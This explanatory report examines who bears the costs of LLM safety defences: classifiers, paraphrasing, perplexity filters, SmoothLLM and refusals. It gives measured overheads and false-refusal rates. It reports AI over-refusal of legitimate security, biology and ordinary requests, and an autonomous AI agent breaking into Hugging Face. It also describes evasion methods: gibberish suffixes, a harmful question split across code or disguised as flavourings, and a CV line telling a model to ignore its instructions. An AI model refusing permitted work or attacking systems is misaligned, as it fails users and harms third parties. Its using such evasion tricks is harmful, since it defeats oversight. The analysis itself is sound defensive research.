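# Who Pays for Input Sanitization in AI Systems: Filters, Paraphrasing and Refusals

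## The defences, the parties and the kinds of cost

Input sanitization is an old practice in software security in which a program cleans or rejects outside input before acting on it. In systems built on large language models, the term covers any step that rewrites, filters or refuses an input to stop a harmful or hidden instruction from taking effect. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these steps to keep people from getting help with malware or dangerous pathogens, and to keep text in a web page or an email from taking control of an assistant that reads it. The steps use computing power, slow answers down and sometimes turn away people with legitimate requests, and these burdens rarely fall entirely on whoever adds the defence.

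In November 2026, a senior product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. The engineer recounts in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that Claude found one flaw with a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic runs an exemption programme, but the engineer balked at its conditions and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

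The safeguard in such cases is a classifier, a separate model that scores a request or an exchange as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example of the reply sent when the classifier flags a request made through Anthropic's API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the model. The reply has the web's status code for success, a stop reason of "refusal" and the category "cyber", but no content. Its usage record shows 412 input tokens (the word fragments by which labs meter text) and no output tokens. Anthropic adds that benign cybersecurity work can also trigger this category.

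Suppose the engineer had reached Claude through a code-review product that another company had built on that API. Three parties would be worse off. The lab, which trains and serves the model, has used computation on a request that it does not charge for in this category, and it may lose the business to GLM. The API customer, which pays the lab to sell the code-review product, has used up part of its rate limit, the cap on how much it may send in a given time. If it monitors only for errors, it will not notice the block, because the API reported the block as a success. The end user, here the engineer, has no answer and still has the flaw.

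### Rewriting, filtering and refusing

Rewriting changes the text and then passes it to the model. The usual method is paraphrase. In the version that *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes, a language model restates the user's message to remove adversarial framing. The same model then responds to the restatement alone, so each request goes through it twice. This is meant to stop attacks that depend on exact wording. Other rewriting methods are cruder. Retokenization splits words into unusual fragments, and SmoothLLM runs several slightly corrupted copies of a prompt and compares the answers.

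A filter decides whether to let text through, without changing it. The simplest kind is a keyword blacklist. The one in *Systematic Evaluation* has nine patterns, covering things such as role-play personas and phrases that try to override instructions. A perplexity filter looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, since machine-made attack strings often resemble gibberish. *Systematic Evaluation* approximates this with a filter that scores text for special characters, signs of encoding, non-Latin script and mixed languages, and blocks anything above 20. Someone writing in Greek or Hindi therefore starts closer to the limit than someone writing in English.

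Classifiers are filters that learn from examples. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on data generated from a written set of rules about what to allow (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) distinguishes input guardrails, which act before the model processes the prompt, from output guardrails, which check the response as it appears. Anthropic's classifiers can block an answer before it starts or partway through. They also read memory, connected services, search results and files (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*), so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block.

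In the narrow sense, refusal is the model itself declining certain requests, as it was trained to do. A developer can strengthen this behaviour with a self-reminder, an instruction at the start of every input to refuse harmful requests however they are framed. This adds only the instruction's tokens to each input.

Not all researchers group the defences this way. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts eleven defences by the step that accounts for most of their running cost and side effects. It puts paraphrase in the same group as self-reminders, and retokenization and SmoothLLM in another.

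Confusingly, Anthropic's API also uses the word "refusal" for a classifier's block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's block carries the special stop reason, whereas a refusal by the model itself comes back as ordinary text. The difference may hardly matter to an end user, but it matters a lot to the API customer, whose software can detect a stop reason and act on it. The customer can set up a fallback that sends the blocked request to another, usually less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, seven Claude models, from the flagship Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5, return blocks that a customer can handle this way. A refusal in plain prose triggers no fallback, and the customer's program will pass it along like any other answer.

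With fallback, the end user waits for both the failed attempt and the second one, then gets the weaker model's answer. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and show a notice, but API customers have to turn fallback on and configure it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model give help it is meant to refuse. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection, which is a different attack. He defines prompt injection as an attack on applications that join a developer's trusted instruction to untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions.

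Under that definition, the untrusted text may come from the user, as when a shopper types commands into a store's chatbot to override the store's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses a narrower definition, in which the misleading text comes from an outsider who is neither the user nor the AI. The narrower definition matters most for costs because the user is then the victim.

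In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, David C describes a company that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model may follow that line because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

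If the lab charges for every request it blocks, someone who tries a thousand phrasings of a jailbreak pays for a thousand blocks, which is a deterrent if the account is their own. In the recruitment case, the same charge goes to the recruiter. The candidate has no account with the lab, pays nothing, and may never learn that a filter caught the hidden line. Suspending the account or demanding identification would not affect the candidate either. Measures that work through the account can put pressure on jailbreakers, but when used against prompt injection they mostly penalise the person under attack.

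Injection is also harder to filter. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an attack that reads like a routine office email about restructuring, and argues that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also limits what the assistant can do if an attack succeeds, for instance by having it ask the user before sending private information to an outside site. This moves part of the work to the end user, who has to read the request and decide. David C expects some risk to remain whatever the developer does.

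Attackers are the fourth party, and the fifth is anyone outside the transaction whom misuse can harm (a "third party"). One organisation can hold two of these roles at once. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had driven the attack, which made Hugging Face a third party to another company's work. Its staff then used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, starting with commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Fortune, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face was therefore also a customer whose legitimate requests were blocked. It moved the analysis to GLM-5.2 on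 its own machines, and said that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A classifier can flag something harmless (a false positive) or let a harmful request through (a false negative). Setting a given classifier to flag more readily reduces false negatives but adds false positives. A better classifier can reduce both, but building one takes research, new training data and time.

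How many of the blocked requests are harmful depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful to begin with. Take a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly fires on 0.5% of harmless ones. (The numbers are invented.) It stops 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It also stops about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocks hit someone who meant harm, although the classifier is right about 99.5% of harmless requests. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-positive rate f, the harmful share of blocks is

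bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If one request in a hundred were harmful, about two thirds of the requests the same classifier blocked would be harmful. Misuse is rare among ordinary users, so most of the people a filter blocks will be innocent unless its false-positive rate is tiny.

Labs knowingly accept that some benign requests will be blocked. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, on the grounds that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. It still keeps a "safety margin" in which the classifier blocks requests that are very probably benign.

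For Anthropic, a false positive is a classifier firing on material outside the area it is meant to guard. A drug developer's question about toxicology lies inside that area, since Anthropic deliberately blocks dual-use research (work that could serve medicine or a weapon). Blocking the question therefore doesn't count as a false positive, even though the developer loses a legitimate answer. "False refusal", the refusal of a legitimate request, is a better term for tracing costs because it includes such cases, as well as refusals by the model itself. The engineer's case may well be a false refusal. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a German report on it, points out that Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on systems one owns, and that a block does not in itself mean a violation. But a filter is triggered by requests that look like an attack and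 cannot check who owns the project.

### Five kinds of cost

| Kind of cost | What it consists of | Who meets it first |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and delay | Classifier runs, extra tokens, second attempts, waiting | The lab, or an API customer that runs its own filter; the end user does the waiting |
| Lost answer quality | A detail that a paraphrase drops; a weaker answer from a fallback model | The end user |
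| False refusals | Lost time, work done by hand, abandoned tasks | The end user, then the API customer who hears the complaint |
| Integration and compliance work | Code that detects blocks and retries them, monitoring, applications for exemptions | The API customer |
| Losses when a defence fails | Stolen data, fraud, physical harm | The end user after an injection; often third parties after a jailbreak |

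Zhang and colleagues measure the top three rows, which they call inference cost, performance impact and over-refusal. They count partial refusals as well as full ones, which is sensible because a partial answer can waste as much of a user's time as no answer.

Integration work is easy to underestimate, and a developer can overlook any of the places where fallback needs to be configured. Anthropic advises API customers to configure it on every path their software uses to send requests, including background jobs and error handlers, and separately for any subagent (a helper model that the main model calls).

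The rows also overlap. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, uses "safety penalty" to mean the friction defenders meet when guardrails interfere with legitimate security work. At first, a false refusal sends an analyst back to manual work during an incident. If the team then keeps a second model in reserve, it also takes on integration work and has two systems to maintain.

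### Who ends up paying

The party that first bears a cost may be able to pass it on. Economists use the term "cost incidence" for who ultimately bears it.

Suppose a lab spends $1.00 on computing to serve a batch of requests and sells the batch for $2.00. A new classifier adds 5% to the computing cost, raising it to $1.05. The lab can keep its price and earn 95 cents instead of a dollar, or it can raise the price to $2.05. If it sells flat monthly subscriptions, it can also keep the fee and cut the allowance from 1,000 requests to 952. Its computing bill then stays the same, and subscribers pay for the classifier by getting fewer requests for the same fee.

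Which of these happens depends on competition and on how readily customers leave. If a rival offers a similar model without the classifier, and switching takes an afternoon, a higher price drives business away and the lab will probably absorb the 5 cents. If all the labs add the same classifier, none can undercut the others by leaving it out, so they are likely to pass the cost on. A lab is also likely to pass it on to an API customer that has spent months fitting its product to one model. In the textbook model of a market with many competing sellers, buyers bear a share S / (S + D) of a small added cost, where S and D measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If supply responds three times as strongly as demand, buyers pay 3.75 of the 5 cents. Only a few labs sell the most capable models, so the formula is a guide to direction here, not a forecast.

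The API customer then faces the same choice with its own users. Unbilled costs also shift between parties. When the engineer left for GLM, Anthropic lost business and so bore part of the cost of that false refusal. Hugging Face could switch because its business is hosting open-weight models, but Cisco Talos doubts that most organisations could do the same at short notice. A security team that cannot switch bears the whole cost of the refusal, and the lab has less reason to notice it.

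## What paraphrasing, filtering and refusal cost to run

The cost of running a defence depends largely on how many extra tokens it makes a model read or write. Reading is cheaper than writing, because a language model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. A long safety instruction in front of every prompt may therefore slow the answer very little, while a defence that needs a second answer roughly doubles the work.

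### Perplexity checks and paraphrasing

Researchers turned to perplexity filters and paraphrasing in 2023 in response to GCG, an automated attack. GCG searches for a short string of gibberish that stops a model from refusing a harmful request when added to the end of it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) adapted countermeasures from research on image classifiers and tested them against GCG.

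A perplexity filter averages the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to each token of the prompt, given the tokens before it,

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

and blocks the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The check takes one pass over the prompt and writes nothing. If the protected model does the scoring, it has to read the prompt anyway, so the extra cost is close to zero. The filter that Jain and colleagues built caught almost every GCG prompt. It also flagged roughly one ordinary instruction in ten, which they considered too many to refuse outright. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead, and the same idea later made classifiers much cheaper.

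Paraphrasing takes a full extra model call. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT, not the target model, write the paraphrases and capped them at 100 tokens. On Vicuna, a small open model, paraphrasing cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds gibberish to a harmful request, from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without the gibberish. On Alpaca, another small model, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the attack.

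Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by 10% to 15% on a standard test. ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the loss.

### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month later, reported that changing a tenth of the characters in GCG's gibberish could bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

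SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy. A judge, which may be a simple search for telltale phrases or another language model, marks each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority. Every request, harmless or not, therefore requires N full answers and N judgements.

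More copies make the vote more reliable, with diminishing returns. If one altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, Robey and colleagues show that the vote defeats it with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Suppose α is 0.8. One copy then stops the attack 80% of the time, five copies 94% and eleven copies 99%. Going from one copy to five costs four extra answers and gains 14 percentage points, while going from five to eleven costs six more and gains only 5.

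The altered copies also contain typing errors the user didn't make. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the resulting trade-off between robustness and normal performance unfavourable, and proposes changes that keep the meaning intact. If a language model has to write these new versions, each one requires an extra call before the model can start on the answer.

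### Self-checks and guard models

A developer can instead use a model to judge the text. In Self-Exam, the model writes its answer and then rereads it to check whether it is harmful. Self-Defend runs the check before the answer, and Intention Analysis has the model identify what the user wants before it responds. Llama Guard uses a separate "guard model" to check the answer before the user gets it.

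These methods mostly add input tokens. When Zhang and colleagues ran the small open model Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, it processed an average of 67 input tokens and generated 504 output tokens per question. Self-Exam, which feeds the model's answer back to it as input, raised these averages to 624 and 560. With Llama Guard, the totals were 789 input tokens and 502 output tokens, and the recorded time and energy per question hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues still count Llama Guard among the two most expensive defences for API users, who pay for input tokens as well as output.

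A self-check runs on the main model, at that model's cost per token. A separate guard classifier can be much smaller and so cheaper to run, which is one reason labs have preferred separate classifiers.

### Eleven defences on six small models

Zhang and colleagues also compared the defences' benefits with their drawbacks. They ran eleven defences on six small open models and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the responses into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The unsafe prompts came from XSTest, a public test set that also contains harmless prompts with alarming words. A model with one of the defences refused to answer one of these harmless prompts, a question about why black beans should never be president, saying that it couldn't help with racial discrimination.

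The results for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B model show the pattern. The refusal columns count only full refusals. The "ordinary" prompts are real user questions from the Open Assistant collection, and the token counts are averages per question from the same collection.

| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Ordinary safe prompts refused | Alarming-looking safe prompts refused | School maths problems solved | Tokens read | Tokens written |
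|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 80% | 51 | 355 |
| Perplexity filter | 14.0% | 43.3% | 18.4% | 80% | 60 | 391 |
| Self-paraphrase | 19.1% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 65% | 129 | 418 |
| Retokenization | 18.5% | 13.0% | 16.1% | 68% | 106 | 346 |
| SmoothLLM | 11.0% | 3.5% | 14.9% | 72% | 304 | 2,125 |
| Self-reminder | 18.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 75% | 86 | 379 |
| Examples of safe answers in the prompt | 15.6% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 78% | 103 | 331 |
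| PriorityGoal (long instruction ranking safety against helpfulness) | 18.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 2% | 796 | 346 |
| Intention Analysis | 9.0% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 30% | 350 | 318 |
| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 36.6% | 52.4% | 50% | 160 | 348 |
| Self-Exam | 14.0% | 3.2% | 21.6% | 80% | 449 | 362 |
| Llama Guard | 14.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 80% | 626 | 358 |

Self-paraphrase, in which the model rewords the prompt for itself, made things worse on five of the six models. On Llama, the share of unsafe prompts accepted rose from 7.5% to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a paraphrase often preserves the harmful intent, but that hardly explains why the model accepted more unsafe prompts than it did with no defence. More likely, rewording puts milder phrases in place of the blunt ones that safety training taught the model to refuse. Rewording also damages useful detail. On a test of exact instructions, such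 as those about format, Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 18%.

Self-Defend accepted the fewest unsafe prompts on every model but one, largely because it refused anything that resembled them. On Mistral, it refused 81% of the safe prompts that looked alarming and 68% of the ordinary ones. Its token use is modest, so it would seem like good value to a developer who looked only at the computing bill and the unsafe prompts.

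The unsafe prompts were all plain requests, with no gibberish suffix or elaborate disguise, so the test doesn't measure resistance to optimised attacks. This puts SmoothLLM at the greatest disadvantage, since a plain request contains nothing fragile for it to break. It wrote about six times as many tokens as the undefended model and took about six times as long, yet on Llama the share of unsafe prompts accepted fell only from 7.5% to 7.0%. Paraphrasing did well against GCG in 2023 and badly here for the same reason. A developer expecting both kinds of prompt could follow Jain and colleagues and paraphrase only what a perplexity filter flags.

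The perplexity filter refused over 40% of ordinary questions on all six models, and a smaller share of the alarming-looking ones. It flags unusual text, and real users probably type less tidily than the people who write test sets. That would also explain why it did not lower the maths scores. Jain and colleagues' filter flagged only about one harmless prompt in ten, so the refusal rate depends heavily on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues recommend such filters as the safest default for general-purpose assistants because they need little computation and preserve accuracy. This is hard to agree with, because an assistant that refused four in ten ordinary questions would lose its users long before the saved computation mattered.

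The models in this study are small and the prompts are in English, so the absolute numbers may not apply to a lab's flagship model.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published a more ambitious guard-model system in early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, both based on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, that guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One read the user's input and the other scored the answer as it appeared. Anthropic generated their training examples from a written set of rules about chemistry, called the "constitution".

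Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model with only its ordinary safety training, and 4.4% of the time against the same model with classifiers added.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from list prices that the system needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and multiplied the tokens each model would handle by Anthropic's prices. Nearly all of the overhead comes from the input classifier, because it reads the long inputs a second time, while the output classifier reads only the short answers. Paraphrasing these inputs in full would add far more computation, because a model would have to write about 32 times as many tokens as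 the answer contains.

The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. These classifiers guarded only against chemical weapons. The same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when its rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. None of the 183 active participants found one in more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it was not viable as a commercial product. The version with few refusals went through mostly automated tests before publication. Anthropic then put a classifier-guarded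 system online for a week to test it with questions about chemical weapons, and one team found a universal jailbreak.

### Probes and the second generation

Attackers learned to get past the two classifiers by making the input and the output each look harmless by itself. They scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or had the model refer to dangerous reagents as food flavourings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run.

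Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe to reduce the computation needed. While a language model reads and writes, it computes many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would use about 8 billion.

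Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so an API customer who wants a private filter in front of a closed model must pay for a separate classifier. A lab, or a company hosting an open model, can use a probe at almost no cost.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. This works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

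Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, with the 2025 design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
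| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the cost column is the final system's computation as a share of the earlier classifiers' computation, not the main model's. If the earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's computation, the final system adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

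The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of traffic to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic presents it as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt 2025 design, which is listed in the table at 0.073%. The two-classifier design without a probe refused even fewer requests. These rates are averages over all users, and a small group whose work resembles forbidden uses may receive most of the refusals.

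Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But one vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the figure for the 2025 design, so the gain in robustness is much less well established than the saving in computation.

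### Why a cascade is cheap

An arrangement in which a cheap check decides what an expensive one will see is a cascade. Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage and c₂ the cost of the second, each as a share of what it costs to run the main model on the same exchange. Let e be the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Every exchange incurs c₁, and only the escalated ones also incur c₂, so

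overhead = c₁ + e × c₂.

The probe in the final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Suppose the probe adds no compute and the second stage uses 20% as much compute as the main model, a round number close to the 2025 figure. The overhead is then 0.055 × 0.20, or 1.1%, in line with Anthropic's estimate.

The formula also reproduces Cunningham and colleagues' other results. In their design with two classifiers in sequence, the first cost a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total is c₂/3 + 0.1c₂, or 0.433c₂. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share they report, because every exchange has to pass through it. Replacing the first classifier with a free probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to 0.055c₂, about an eighth as much, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

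Overhead varies by customer. A vaccine maker might have half of its exchanges escalated, which would raise the overhead on its traffic to 10%, compared with the average of 1.1%. The lab would spend more on computing to serve that company even if the classifier never blocked anything.

A cascade can also miss attacks that its second stage would have caught, because the second stage runs only on exchanges that the first one flags. In the two-classifier design, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. This is practical because a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, while one at the second stage denies a user an answer.

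### Agents with memory

Some agents keep notes from conversations and retrieve them later. An attacker who plants a false note can influence the agent's answers weeks afterwards, so developers have begun to screen what agents store and retrieve. Agents are rarely under attack, and *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this screening when they are not.

Bhowmik tested four defences on an agent that read harmless conversations from a public collection, 750 turns per run, and answered 255 questions about them. Each set-up ran three times. Two of the defences make no model calls. One searches each turn for eight patterns typical of injected instructions, and the other rejects turns that didn't come from the user. Neither added tokens or blocked anything. The third defence asks a model whether each turn looks suspicious, which added 1.5% to the tokens the undefended agent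 used. The fourth, a reranker, asks a model whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question, which added 3.0%. All four together added 4.5%. The overhead is small because the model reads only a short text for each check and gives a one-word verdict.

The mistakes were less evenly spread. The check on incoming turns blocked 9 of 2,250. The reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and because each question draws on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to distrust only two. The reranker receives a short fragment without the question or the conversation the fragment came from, so it has little information on which to base a judgment.

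Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any of the defences, though the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Many of the dropped memories were irrelevant to the question anyway. An earlier version reported a loss of 4.4 points from the reranker, but it compared agents running on different models, and the change of model explained about two thirds of the loss. Token counts can also mislead in the other direction, because they leave out ordinary tasks that a defence stops an agent from completing. Bhowmik cites a test in which an injection detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed from 69% to 41.5%.

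### The wait for a checked answer

A defence can add very little computation and still make people wait. Chat services normally stream answers, displaying each word as the model produces it. If a model writes 60 tokens a second, the user can start reading a streamed 600-token answer almost at once. If a guard model has to approve the complete answer first, the user waits ten seconds, plus the time the check takes. Self-Exam and SmoothLLM both cause this delay because they evaluate complete answers. Paraphrasing instead delays generation, because the model can't begin its answer until the paraphrased prompt is ready. At the same speed, a 100-token paraphrase takes nearly two seconds.

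Sharma and colleagues designed their output classifier to avoid most of the wait. After every token, it estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful and stops the stream once the estimate crosses a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier checks tokens in small batches. Holding back 30 tokens at a time would put the user half a second behind the model in the example above.

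When an answer is streamed, nobody can take back what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting off blocked answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. In 117 of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the text up to that point was already harmful. Their prototype also had a bug that let through as many as 128 tokens after the classifier had fired. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to the bug.

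That compromise works less well for agents. A user can stop reading a bad answer halfway, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent, so the check has to finish before each irreversible action. A half-second check before every step of a 40-step task adds 20 seconds.

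## What wrongly refused requests cost, and whom

A false refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request, whether by a filter or by the model itself. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts both, because the difference doesn't matter to the user. If a fallback model answers instead, the refusal still happened, but it usually does less harm.

A lab can't directly measure false refusals in real traffic because it can see what people ask but not why. Labs and researchers publish other rates instead. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, these ranged from 0.01% to nearly 100%.

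### Four different rates

The 0.01% is the share of test prompts the model refused when Anthropic asked it harmless questions on sensitive subjects without its production classifiers. Such tests make models easy to compare, but the result depends on the prompts and on which safeguards are running.

A lab can also report the share of real requests that its safeguards refuse. For example, the rates for Anthropic's two generations of Constitutional Classifiers were 0.38% and 0.05%. These rates include refused attacks, but attacks are probably too rare to change them much.

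For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic instead reported that safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly, in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is higher than the share of requests would be. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a block, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.26% of requests.

One flagged message can affect every later answer in a conversation, which the share of blocked requests doesn't measure. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch unless the user changes it back. Changing back may trigger the same block again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

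For a biologist, the most important rate is the share of biologists' requests that the safeguards refuse. Labs rarely publish this, but outside testers came close to measuring it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, cites a report by Vals AI, which evaluates models, that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

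### Test sets that provoke refusals

XSTest and OR-Bench are the best-known test sets for false refusals. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, many of which use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

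OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, is much larger because language models wrote it. The models generated harmful requests, then rewrote them to make them harmless but still suspicious-sounding. Other models removed any that remained harmful. This left about 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that leading models tended to refuse.

Both sets consist of the rare requests that safeguards are most likely to misclassify, so their refusal rates are far higher than those in production. The hard subset is more extreme because its creators selected prompts that had caused refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested the guard model WildGuard on both parts of OR-Bench. The results imply that it blocked 78 of 100 hard prompts but only 13 of 100 from the general set. For Llama Guard, the figures were 10 and 1. A buyer who saw only one of these numbers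 could easily misjudge how often either guard would block customers' requests.

Small test sets also can't measure how often a system wrongly refuses requests in production. At a true rate of 0.05%, XSTest's 250 safe prompts would produce one refusal every eight runs on average. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

The latest Claude models do very well on similar tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives results on harmless requests in 16 sensitive policy areas and seven languages, again without the production classifiers.

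| Model | Refused through the API, with no system prompt | Refused on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The Claude.ai rates are higher because the app adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that includes safety rules. For Fable 5.1, this prompt raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%, while false refusals rose by a third of a percentage point, which looks like a good trade. But the classifiers were turned off in these tests, and they seem to cause most of the blocks that Fable users complain about.

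### Blocking 5,000 requests to stop 95 attacks

Even a low false refusal rate blocks many legitimate requests on a large service. Suppose a lab handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier catches 95 of them. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests a day, or about 53 for every attack it stops. At 0.38%, it blocks about 38,000, or about 400 for every attack it stops.

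Catching the last few attacks means blocking even more legitimate requests per attack. Suppose the lab makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99 attacks instead of 95 but the false refusal rate rises from 0.05% to 0.1%. The lab then blocks 5,000 more legitimate requests to stop four more attacks, or 1,250 for each additional attack.

Anthropic chose to accept more wrongly refused requests with Fable 5. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made its safety margin for cybersecurity, meaning the probably harmless requests it blocks anyway, much larger than for any earlier model.

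Whether 1,250 wrongly refused requests are too many depends on how much harm the attack would do. That many refusals would be justified to prevent an epidemic, but not to prevent a rude poem. In either case, the people wrongly refused get no more protection than anyone else.

### Which component refused?

A developer who wants fewer false refusals has to know whether the filter or the main model is causing them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that this is easy to tell when the filter is a guard model, because it returns a fixed message for each request it blocks and the main model never sees that request. Counting the fixed messages gives the number of refusals by the guard, and any other refusals come from the main model.

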